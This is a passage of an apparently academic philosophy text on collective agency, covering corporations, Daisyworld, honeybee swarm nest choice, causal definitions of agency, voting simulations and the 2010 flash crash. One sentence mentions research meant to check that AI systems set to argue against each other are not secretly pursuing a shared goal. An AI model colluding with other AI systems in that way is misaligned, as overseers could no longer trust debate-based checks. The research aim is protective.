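Interpretivists could also give up the restriction to outward behaviour. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, criticises those who ignore an organization's inner workings, as we ignore other people's brain processes. Corver remains an interpretivist, but argues that our main evidence for the organization's attitudes should be what we know about the beliefs, desires and intentions of the members involved in those workings.

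The Ford example shows why this might help. Ford might discount its trucks to clear unsold stock or to drive a competitor out of the market. The discount alone fits either reason, but the executives know the real one, and it affects what Ford will do once the stock is gone. In Strohmaier's last case, the interpreter could ask the five people what happened at the meeting.

Strohmaier regards any such move as a retreat to functionalism. An interpretivist can answer that the members' attitudes are only evidence, and that having an attitude still consists in being predictable in a certain way. But this makes the redundancy problem harder to avoid, because if we have to interpret the executives before we can interpret Ford, we need a reason to interpret Ford as well.

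One reason to interpret Ford as well as its members would be that Ford's plans can outlast the people who made them. Suppose an observer learns from the directors in March that Ford has cut its prices to drive out a competitor and means to keep them low until it succeeds. By September, most of those directors have left. The observer can no longer learn much about Ford from their personal attitudes, but can still predict low prices by attributing the plan to Ford. As the critic can point out, this prediction will come true only if the new directors have adopted the plan, but the observer could make it without knowing who they were.

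## Ecosystems and honeybee swarms: does the pattern survive disturbance?

A plan made at Ford could outlast the directors who made it, and Pettit requires a similar robustness of all agents. An agent's behaviour must keep fitting its goal when the parts that produce the behaviour vary (internal robustness) and when the surroundings vary (situational robustness). An interpretivist can use this requirement to exclude collectives that seem to pursue a goal only because nothing has got in their way.

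### A robot that tidies the kitchen

Pettit's example is a robot that puts objects in a bin in a kitchen. If we see it bin one bottle, it may only have run through a fixed series of movements that happened to end at the bin. We have better reason to attribute a goal if the robot is situationally robust, meaning that it still bins the bottle when viewing it from another angle, also bins a can, and does the same in another room. The robot is internally robust if the bottle still ends up in the bin despite changes in the robot's own workings, such as the different signals each view of the bottle produces in its circuits or the wear on its motors.

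A marionette could put the same objects in the same bin, but only because a puppeteer keeps adjusting the strings. If a string snaps, nothing in the marionette makes up for it. Peacocke's remote-controlled body is more elaborate, but it depends on an outside controller in the same way.

A machine that works from a lookup table fails for another reason. It stores the exact movements for every situation, so with a large enough table it could match the robot in any kitchen. But each entry works independently, so if a fault erases the entry for a bottle behind the door, nothing else in the machine will get that bottle to the bin.

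An interpretivist can accept both requirements, since they concern what a system would do if something changed. Pettit also denies that a heating system is an agent, but the requirements are less decisive in this case. A heating system is slightly robust, because it keeps a room at twenty degrees in frost or sunshine and goes on doing so after someone replaces the boiler. But if someone pushes a sofa against the radiator, it can only leave the boiler on for longer. Pettit sets no threshold for how much variation an agent's behaviour must survive, so we can use the requirements to show that the robot is more robust than the heating system, but not to determine exactly where agency begins.

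They do suggest an intervention test, in which we change one part of a system or its surroundings and see whether the behaviour adjusts to still reach the supposed goal. We have to name the goal beforehand, because otherwise we could count whatever the system did next as a success, as with the lectern.

### Daisyworld

Researchers can run such tests on a model planet, though not on a real one. In the 1970s, James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help keep the earth habitable. The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that this would require foresight or planning by the organisms. As Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in *Daisyworld*, Lovelock invented an imaginary planet to show that neither was necessary.

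Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave the mathematics. Only two kinds of daisy grow on the planet. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, so the places where they grow are warmer than average. White daisies reflect more, so their patches are cooler. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C:

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

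Here β is the growth rate and T is the temperature of the patch. The area α that each kind covers changes at the rate

α × (xβ − γ)

where x is the share of the planet that is still bare and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3.

Suppose the planet's sun slowly brightens. At first the planet is so cold that only black daisies can grow, and they warm it as they spread. Later the black patches become too hot, and white daisies, which reflect more sunlight, start to replace them. Eventually only white daisies are left. When even they overheat, they die out and the temperature jumps. Lenton and Lovelock (2001), in *Daisyworld revisited*, calculate that while there are daisies, the sun brightens enough to warm a lifeless planet by 60 °C, but Daisyworld's temperature stays within a range of 11 °C.

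Nothing on Daisyworld represents a target temperature, as the setting on a thermostat does. The steadiness follows from the two equations. When both kinds of daisy cover a constant area, xβ must equal γ for each of them. Both have the same x and γ, so they must also have the same β. The growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5 °C and the black patches are warmer, so they must be as far above 22.5 °C as the white patches are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, the patches differ by 10 °C, which puts the black ones at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. As long as both kinds survive, their patches return to those temperatures however bright the sun is.

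### Disturbing the planet

Watson and Lovelock tested what would happen if the usual way of keeping the temperature steady were blocked. They supposed that white clouds form over the warm black patches, so that black daisies cool the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature fairly steady. This happened because daisies grow more slowly as the temperature moves away from 22.5 °C in either direction, so whether they warm or cool the planet, they eventually reach a point where spreading further slows their own growth.

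Some evolutionary biologists had predicted that the system would be ruined by "cheats", daisies that make no pigment but still benefit from the climate the others maintain. Lenton and Lovelock added grey daisies that grew 5 per cent faster because they made no pigment. The grey daisies took over while the sun was mild, but white daisies replaced them once it was hot enough for the benefit of pigment to outweigh that advantage. The range over which life could persist did not change.

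They also killed half of the daisies at once. Over most of the range, the resulting change in temperature shrank to 37 per cent of its initial size in about two generations. Under a bright sun, however, the cull could make the system collapse. This happened at a brightness of 1.35 on the model's scale, although undisturbed daisies lasted until about 1.5. After a collapse, white daisies could not return until the brightness had fallen to about 1.16.

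Daisyworld is therefore much more robust than a heating system. It withstands a large change in its surroundings, the loss of half its parts, and even the loss of one of its two species. If robustness were enough for agency, we would have to count the planet as an agent.

Daisyworld shouldn't count as an agent, because attributing a goal to it makes our predictions worse. If we say that it wants to stay at 22.5 °C, we would expect its average temperature to stay the same as the sun brightens, or perhaps to rise slightly if the planet can't fully compensate. Watson and Lovelock prove that the average instead falls while both kinds of daisy are present. In their simplified equations, a black patch is warmer than the average by 20 × (A − 0.25), where A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects. If white daisies spread until A has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, this difference grows from 3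 °C to 7 °C. The black patches are still at 27.5 °C, so the average must have dropped from 24.5 °C to 20.5 °C. We can predict this drop from how daisies grow, but not from the planet's supposed goal alone.

Attributing a different goal, such as keeping the daisies alive, wouldn't let us predict the temperature, and we can already use the equations to predict when the daisies will survive.

Watson and Lovelock call the step from Daisyworld to the earth "rather tenuous", and real ecosystems may recover less well than Daisyworld does. Lenton and Lovelock mention a climate model in which the south-western Sahara could be green under the earth's present orbit, but stays a desert because it starts with no vegetation. If the ground stayed bare after a forest fire because the trees had been keeping the local climate wet, no remaining process would tend to bring them back.

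### How a swarm chooses a home

A honeybee swarm is a better candidate for a group with a goal. When a colony outgrows its hive in spring, the old queen leaves with about half the workers. They gather in a cluster, usually on a branch, while several hundred scouts look for a hollow tree or other cavity to live in.

A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance to show other scouts where the site is. They visit it and may dance for it too. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) filmed the dances and found that scouts advertised better sites more strongly. In one swarm, dances averaged 37.5 waggle runs for a good nest box and 14.2 for a mediocre one. Scouts danced longer for the good box and left less time between runs. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) describe the resulting feedback, in which more dancing brings more visitors, who then dance too, until one site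 dominates.

Scouts also interfere with one another by giving stop signals, in which a scout butts a dancer with her head while vibrating briefly. A dancer stops dancing after receiving enough of these signals. Seeley (2011) offered each of two swarms a pair of identical boxes and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. Before a swarm had chosen, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the rival box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After a swarm had chosen, the numbers were similar, with 185 from scouts that had visited the rival box and 210 from scouts that had visited the dancers' own. The signals then helped to end all the dancing, so that the scouts would be in the cluster when it left.

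Without this pattern, a swarm could deadlock between two equally good sites. According to Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*, the simulated swarm in Seeley's mathematical model of the process got stuck between two sites if the bees gave no stop signals or gave them indiscriminately.

A quorum of scouts at one nest site, rather than agreement among all the scouts, seems to trigger a swarm's preparations to leave. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, watched four swarms and counted the bees at two nest boxes. Before a swarm leaves, scouts make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The piping began when at least 10 to 15 bees had gathered at one box, even if scouts were still dancing for the other. In one swarm, it first began when the dancing was almost evenly divided.

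### Five boxes, one of them good

Seeley and Buhrman tested how well this process works on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few trees and therefore few natural nest sites. They offered each of five swarms one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, all with the same small entrance. They put the large box in a different position for each swarm, and the people counting the scouts did not know which box was the large one.

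Four of the five swarms chose the large box. Random choice would produce exactly four successes with probability 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The order in which scouts found the boxes didn't determine the choice either. In the first trial, they found one of the small boxes nearly four hours before the large one. In the trial that failed, scouts visited the large box but, for unknown reasons, hardly danced for it. Five trials give only a rough idea of how reliable swarms are, but random choice is a poor explanation of the result.

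In earlier trials, three swarms had a choice between a 40-litre and a 15-litre box. When scouts were gathering at the larger box, Seeley and Buhrman widened its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, and bees dislike large entrances. In each trial, the number of scouts there fell, the number at the smaller box rose, and the swarm took off for the smaller box, in one case within an hour.

The swarms also coped with changes to their parts. The researchers removed any bee that danced for a site other than the boxes. They also kept the queen in a small cage, so she could not have led the way. When a swarm set off without her, the bees turned back and clustered around her again. On a stormy afternoon, one swarm watched by Seeley and Visscher stopped piping when the sky darkened, started again when it cleared, and stopped when the clouds came back, though many scouts were still at the chosen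 box.

If we say that a swarm wants the best home available, we can predict that it will prefer the large box, switch when someone spoils it, and wait for good weather. A non-intentional rule such as "swarms go to the roomiest box with a small entrance" could give us the first two predictions, just as Dennett's plain thermostat had a rival description of this kind. But the rule doesn't predict that the swarm will wait out a storm. We would have to add a rule for each further disturbance, whereas a single goal covers them all, as Bennett's unity condition requires. The gain is real but modest, because we still need to know what bees look for in a home.

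The swarm's goal is also harder to reduce to its members' goals than the stadium crowd's was. A scout that has found a mediocre box advertises it, and can do so without comparing it with any other. The site that scouts favour most early on may therefore be the wrong one. In the first trial, all the scouts seen at the boxes during the first few hours were at small ones, yet the swarm chose the large one.

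A critic can still predict the choice from the scouts' rules for dancing, following and giving stop signals. Someone who counted the dances would even have had a good chance of predicting the failed trial, which we would get wrong by attributing to the swarm a desire for the best home. But they couldn't make that prediction until the dancing began. An interpreter who knew only about the boxes could predict which one the swarm would choose before the first scout left the cluster, and would have been right four times out of five.

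### Does natural selection strengthen the case?

Seeley and Buhrman treat the swarm as a unit that natural selection has shaped. Colonies compete with one another and reproduce by swarming. A colony whose swarms chose bad homes would leave fewer descendants, so selection between colonies can favour scouts that help their swarm choose well.

Biologists object that ecosystems are not selected in this way. Natural selection can produce a good regulator without foresight, but it needs a population of competing units that reproduce and pass on their traits. A forest does not have daughter forests that inherit its way of recovering from fire, and the earth has no offspring. On Daisyworld, selection acts on individual daisies, and the colour that suits a daisy's own patch also happens to push the planet's temperature in a useful direction.

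Lenton and Lovelock accept that this connection is much clearer on Daisyworld than in many of the Earth's feedbacks. Plants and microbes that speed up the weathering of rock remove carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. They probably evolved to do this because weathering releases phosphorus and other nutrients they need. Their effect on the climate was a by-product, and at times it has made conditions worse for them.

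Interpretivists can't make selection part of what it is to have a goal, because a swarm that came together by accident and behaved just like other swarms would be just as predictable from the intentional stance. But selection can give us what Bennett asked for, a reason to expect a past pattern to continue in new circumstances. We can expect a swarm to choose sensibly among plywood boxes on an island its ancestors never saw, because those ancestors survived by choosing well in many other places. We have no such reason to expect an ecosystem to keep its temperature steady once the traits that help single organisms stop helping the whole.

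This evidence is limited even for bees, because Seeley and Buhrman judged which boxes were good by which ones bees preferred. They assumed, but had not yet measured, that colonies do better in the homes bees prefer. Being shaped by natural selection also isn't enough to make something an agent. Sweating evolved because it cools the body, but we don't say that sweat glands want to cool it.

### Systems that keep themselves going

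Another way to distinguish agents from mere patterns is to ask whether a system maintains itself. This idea comes from enactivism, an approach to the mind that starts from how living things sustain themselves. Lewis-Martin (2022) applies it to groups in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* On this account, a group agent must be operationally closed, which means that its processes produce and sustain one another. If process A sustains B, B sustains C and C sustains A, the three form a closed system. A group agent must also be precarious, which means that each process would run down without the others.

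A university qualifies because teaching, research and administration depend on one another. John and Jane, who agree to paint their house together, don't qualify, because Jane can carry on painting if John is injured. Lewis-Martin also accepts a case that List and Pettit reject, in which people on a beach form a human chain to save a swimmer. The chain breaks if somebody in the middle lets go, and it doesn't matter that the group exists for only a few minutes.

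By this standard, many ecosystems would qualify again. Plants feed the insects that pollinate them, and fungi turn dead plants into nutrients for living ones. Under a hot sun, Daisyworld is closed and precarious too, because its white daisies keep the planet cool enough for them to survive, and if too many die, the rest die too. Lewis-Martin also requires an agent to act on its surroundings, and to do so according to goals or norms. But plants and single-celled organisms are supposed to meet these conditions simply by acting to survive, and it is hard to see why a forest wouldn't meet them in the same way.

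Lewis-Martin insists that agency doesn't require a mind, and thinks it a mistake to exclude the human chain because it lacks beliefs and desires. The account therefore gives interpretivists no reason to attribute beliefs to an ecosystem. It offers a different notion of agency, in which survival counts as a goal whether or not attributing that goal improves predictions.

Lewis-Martin's requirement also conflicts with Pettit's robustness requirement. When Jane finishes the house without John, the pair's project has survived the loss of a part, which is evidence that the pair is an agent on Pettit's requirement and evidence against it on Lewis-Martin's. The human chain counts as an agent on Lewis-Martin's requirement partly because it breaks easily. The kitchen robot doesn't produce or repair itself, so adding self-maintenance to Pettit's requirements would exclude his own example of an agent.

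### Regulating and pursuing

Robustness distinguishes the kitchen robot from a marionette, but Daisyworld shows that a system can be robust through regulation alone, without pursuing a goal. So we also have to ask how the system copes with disturbance. The daisies respond only to the temperature of their own patches, while the swarm changes what it does in response to information about places most of its members have never visited. Formal causal definitions of agency try to make this kind of dependence precise.

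Because the swarm relies on information, it can be misinformed. Suppose someone widened the entrance of the chosen box just after the last scout had left it. We would expect the swarm to set off for the box anyway, and we could explain this by saying it "believed" the box was still good. Nothing similar can happen to Daisyworld, since the actual temperature of each patch determines how the daisies grow. This difference isn't decisive by itself, because a thermostat can also be misled by a candle under its sensor. But a thermostat has only one kind of response, whereas a swarm can go on searching, switch sites, wait or turn back.

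An interpretivist should probably accept that a swarm has a simple goal and a few simple beliefs during the days it spends looking for a home. This is easier to accept than the same claim about a traffic jam, because hardly anyone is sure that a swarm has no goals, and some biologists have called swarms "collective brains". The same reasoning doesn't apply to an ecosystem, however well it recovers, unless attributing a goal to it lets us predict something that we couldn't predict as easily from its plants, animals and climate.

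## Simulated voters: a causal test of collective agency

When someone spoils a swarm's chosen nest box, the swarm changes its choice because that choice would now lead to something worse. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adjust in this way, changing its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

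### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3.

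A mouse will head left if it has learned over many trials that the cheese is now usually on the left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time, because heading left is then the best way to reach the right.

We can also find out what the mouse is after by breaking the link between its position and whether it gets the cheese. It would then stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

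Orseau and colleagues' observer used only a triangle's actual moves to judge whether it was an agent. The observer would have learned very little from a single choice between left and right. A single choice can be enough for Kenton and colleagues, because they ask how that choice would change under other conditions.

An ordinary thermostat fails their test because it would still switch the heater on whenever the room got cold, even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count as an agent the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it. They also count the process that trains a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

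### One decision-maker in place of many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They start with a detailed model of how the members affect one another, and look for a simpler model in which one rational decision-maker takes the place of several. The members form a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. In simplified notation, the requirement is

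P(τ(V) | do y) = P(V* | do ω(y))

V is the set of variables in the detailed model, such as the votes of a thousand citizens. The function τ translates them into V*, the variables of the simpler model, such as the country's level of pollution. The "do" marks a change someone makes from outside. The change y might be a tax on some of the citizens, and ω translates it into a change in the simpler model, perhaps in how much the country wants to pollute. We should get the same answer whether we work out the tax's effects on every citizen and then summarise them, or summarise the tax first and then work out what a single decision-maker would do.

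Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries only to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. Neither part is trying to get the reward, but together they seem to pursue it.

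Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery robot that works this way must choose between two streets. The north street is clear 90 per cent of the time and the south street 20 per cent. The robot gets its reward with probability 0.8 on a clear street and 0.1 on a blocked one. An accurate critic scores the north street at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 and the south street at 0.24, so the actor goes north. If the streets swap conditions, the scores swap too, and the actor goes south. A single decision-maker who wanted the reward would calculate the same numbers and make the same choices.

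Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could describe an actor and critic as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a case with one decision, two actions and two possible outcomes. The proof covers changes to the streets and the rewards, but not to the critic, because the simpler model has nothing that corresponds to the critic. If someone fixed the critic's score for the south street at 1, the actor would go south even when the north street was better. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends on which changes we consider.

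The pair's goal differs from both the actor's and the critic's, whereas the stadium crowd's goal was just what each person wanted. But we can still predict everything the pair does from its two parts. The proof shows that the simpler description is accurate, not that it predicts anything the parts don't.

### Empty goals and fixed rules

Any policy is rational for an agent that values every outcome equally, as McGregor and colleagues also found, so even the rock behaves rationally for some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. This excludes the rock, whose behaviour follows the same rule however wide the pipe is.

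The exclusion doesn't go far enough. Suppose a traffic light automatically copies its timings from the light at the next junction, so its policy changes whenever engineers change the timings there. Any timings are rational for something that values all outcomes equally, so the light counts as a non-trivial agent with an empty goal. Kenton and colleagues also check whether the policy would still change if the system's actions had no effects. A mouse would stop adapting if its moves made no difference. This check rules out the traffic light, because it would go on copying the other light even if no driver could see it.

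Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that members who never adapt their policies to changes elsewhere cannot form a non-trivial agent. The online sellers' pricing bots are an example, unless their owners rewrite them to suit the market. Each bot lowers its price when another seller does, but it always follows the same rule. The result wouldn't apply to the people leaving the stadium, even if they ignored one another, because each would choose differently if the gates led somewhere else.

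The result holds because the members keep the same policies whichever change is made to the group's surroundings. Together they therefore respond to any given information in the same way, so the group's policy stays the same too. This argument also assumes that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simpler model distinguishes all the different information on which the members act. Suppose office workers carry umbrellas in rain and wear boots in snow, but the simpler model records only "bad weather". If winters became snowier, the group's response to bad weather would seem to change from umbrellas to boots, although no worker had changed their habits.

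Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help show that AI systems meant to argue against each other are not secretly pursuing a shared goal. This theorem could help show this only for systems whose policies stay fixed.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To test the idea on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The smallest had 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility function

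U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose from the total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers then lowered a for many of the citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might do, and calculated how much each country would pollute once no voter had a reason to vote differently.

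The simulation compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximises their total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of the levels citizens vote for. Under a random dictator, it picks a citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

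The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with one decision-maker, whose utility function has the same form but with coefficients A, B and D. Setting the slope of this function to zero gives the country's best level of pollution:

q = α/2 − δQ

Here α = A/B measures how much the country wants to pollute, and δ = D/B measures how far it cuts back as the total rises. For the first two rules, the researchers estimated δ by changing preferences only in the other countries and seeing how each country responded. For the random dictator, they used the average δ of the citizens. They assumed that changes in the citizens' preferences would alter only α. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to calculate the five values of α from the changes made to all 1,000 citizens, and tested it on 500 new sets.

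| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The errors are summed across the five countries and averaged over the test cases. The baseline always predicts that pollution stays at the levels from before anyone's preferences changed. For the random dictator, those levels are averaged over many draws.

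The researchers knew in advance that the first rule would fit, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly the decision-maker that the simpler model describes, and the remaining error of 0.062 measures only how well the network learned a translation that was certain to exist. The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a single decision-maker would fit it.

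Under the random dictator rule, each country does what a rational decision-maker would do on any one occasion, because a single rational citizen, drawn at random, is in charge. If we knew which citizen had been drawn, we could predict the country's pollution from that citizen's utility function. The model fails because we can't tell from the changes in preferences whose preferences will count. The countries therefore act rationally each time but have no stable goal from one occasion to the next.

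### Is the translation too flexible?

The neural network in this simulation has a lot of freedom, and it could make agency cheap again. Rearranging the formula for the country's best level gives

α = 2(q + δQ)

Suppose δ is 0.4. Polluting 2 units when the total is 8 is rational for a country if α is 10.4, and polluting 3 units when the total is 9 is rational if α is 13.2. Whatever a country does, some goal makes it rational, as with the lectern, so assuming that countries are rational rules out no behaviour by itself. The predictions depend on whether the network can find the right α from the changes made to the citizens.

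A network's error could fall as far below the baseline for things that have no goals as it did for the countries. Suppose we replace the countries with five ponds and the changes in preferences with adjustments to 1,000 taps. If the ponds don't affect one another, δ is zero and the formula becomes q = α/2. The network could learn to predict each pond's water level from the taps, double it, and report the result as the amount of water the pond wants.

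This is possible because the baseline ignores the changes. A fairer baseline would use the same information to predict pollution directly. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each country's α falls in proportion to the total reduction in its citizens' a, and each country's pollution depends linearly on the five values of α. A weighted sum of the changes therefore predicts pollution exactly, without attributing a goal to any country.

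Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have met a similar problem. They use causal abstraction to test whether a network follows a simpler procedure, by translating its internal states into the procedure's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any procedure. It reports a perfect match even for untrained language models, on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence.

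Limiting the translation to simple linear functions helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but doesn't affect the rest of the model. A linear translation can combine this neuron with whatever makes the model's verbs singular or plural. Intervening on the combination then makes it look as though the model chose between "is" and "are" according to the subject's gender. They also found such misleading translations in real models, and conclude that matching a procedure's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

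The voting simulation is less vulnerable than these cases because the network had to predict outcomes it was not trained on, and its predictions failed for the random dictator. But the ponds would also pass that test. Jørgensen and colleagues leave further limits on ω to the context, so an interpretivist has to supply them.

We could test for a goal by changing what pollution does, as Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests. The simulation changed what citizens wanted, and therefore how much the other countries polluted, but it never changed how a country's own pollution affected the total. Suppose the wind began to carry half of one country's pollution out to sea. If the country is maximising its utility function, its best level of pollution becomes α/2 − (δ/2)Q, so it should cut back only half as much as before for each unit of the total. The weighted sum gives us no reason to expect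 this. If the country did respond this way, attributing a goal to it would have let us predict something new. A pond would not do the same unless something in its workings happened to have that effect.

### How goal-directed is a stone?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how much better we can predict behaviour by attributing a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A model of a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes can match this rate. It gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit per choice. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to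 be an accident.

This score comes in degrees, which MacDermott and colleagues consider an advantage over a yes-or-no definition. They also object that Kenton and colleagues never explain how to decide which variables describe a policy and which describe ordinary events. The same mouse can be modelled with or without variables for its policy, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them.

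Their own measure depends on which goals we consider. If we allow a goal of performing certain movements, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. They avoid this by considering goals about things other than the movements themselves, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system, and they suggest that measuring it under interventions might help separate real goals from accidental ones.

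Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, raise three problem cases against MacDermott and colleagues. In the first, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese and wandering at random looks like the best strategy. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its behaviour is also the best possible, just as if it were trying to get cheese. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall into it whichever way it goes.

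MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which Rajcic and Søgaard admit may deal with the stone example. They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices do lead to different positions along the way. But the definition gives zero here too, because if every policy achieves the goal equally well, attributing that goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. That is true, but an interpretivist attributes a goal only when doing so improves prediction, and a score of zero means that it doesn't. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may still want cheese, and we could test that by offering it some.

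Rajcic and Søgaard don't think it would help to look inside the system instead. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. An interpretivist can accept this, because interpretivism does not require a goal to have a recognisable internal form.

### Two mice and a market

Measuring goals in groups is harder when each member's best move depends on what the others do, as with Rajcic and Søgaard's two mice. Predicting what the mice will do takes game theory, which looks for equilibria, combinations of policies in which no individual could do better by changing only its own. The computation needed to find equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

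Jørgensen and colleagues designed their framework for several decision-makers, and their whole simulation runs in a few minutes on a laptop. That answers the objection for simple cases. But their simulated citizens had simple utility functions and voted on a single number, while real people and AI systems face much more complicated choices.

Surprisingly, the framework also implies that members can share a goal without counting as one agent. Suppose, to adapt one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, that two mice can get cheese only by pushing the same block together. The block on the left hides one piece for them to share, the block on the right hides two, and they get nothing if they split up. Pushing either block together is an equilibrium, since neither mouse gains by leaving alone, but a single decision-maker controlling both mice would always choose the right-hand block. The mice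 therefore don't count as one agent, although they want exactly the same thing. They would count as one if each chose on the assumption that the other would follow its lead. Kenton and colleagues' procedure errs in the opposite direction. As the researchers acknowledge, it wrongly classifies a human and a robot as one agent when the two share a goal.

Conversely, members with opposing goals might form a collective agent. Pettit regards talk of what markets want as only figurative, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that seem unified. They don't apply their test to a market, but a simple one would pass it. Suppose four people would pay up to £10, £8, £6 and £4 for a crate of apples, and four growers would accept at least £3, £5, £7 and £9. At a price of £6.50, two crates change hands. A planner who wanted to maximise everyone's combined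 gain would also arrange two sales, because a third would cost the grower £7 and be worth only £6 to the buyer. If a frost raises every grower's minimum by £4, both the market and the planner would make only the one sale that is still worthwhile.

We can therefore predict how this market will respond to the frost by treating it as a single agent that wants to maximise the combined gain. But predicting what the planner would do requires the same eight prices as predicting what the buyers and growers will do, and the calculation is no shorter. The market passes the causal test, but treating it as an agent gives no predictive advantage, so an interpretivist who requires one can agree with Pettit.

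## Trading programs: the 2010 flash crash and learned collusion

People attribute moods and wishes to financial markets far more readily than to a market for apples. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and it was natural to say that the market had wanted to sell. Computer programs did much of the trading. At the worst moment, an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. This pause makes the crash an unusually useful case, because we can ask whether the market kept pursuing lower prices after it was interrupted.

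### From 2:32 to 3:08

The staffs of the two American regulators responsible, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of orders to buy E-minis had dropped by 55 per cent since the early morning.

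At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of a similar kind, the company had used both people and programs and had taken price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

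Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began selling them.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of their contracts, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
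| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

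Some individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had switched off their programs, so the only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

### What does "the market wanted to sell" predict?

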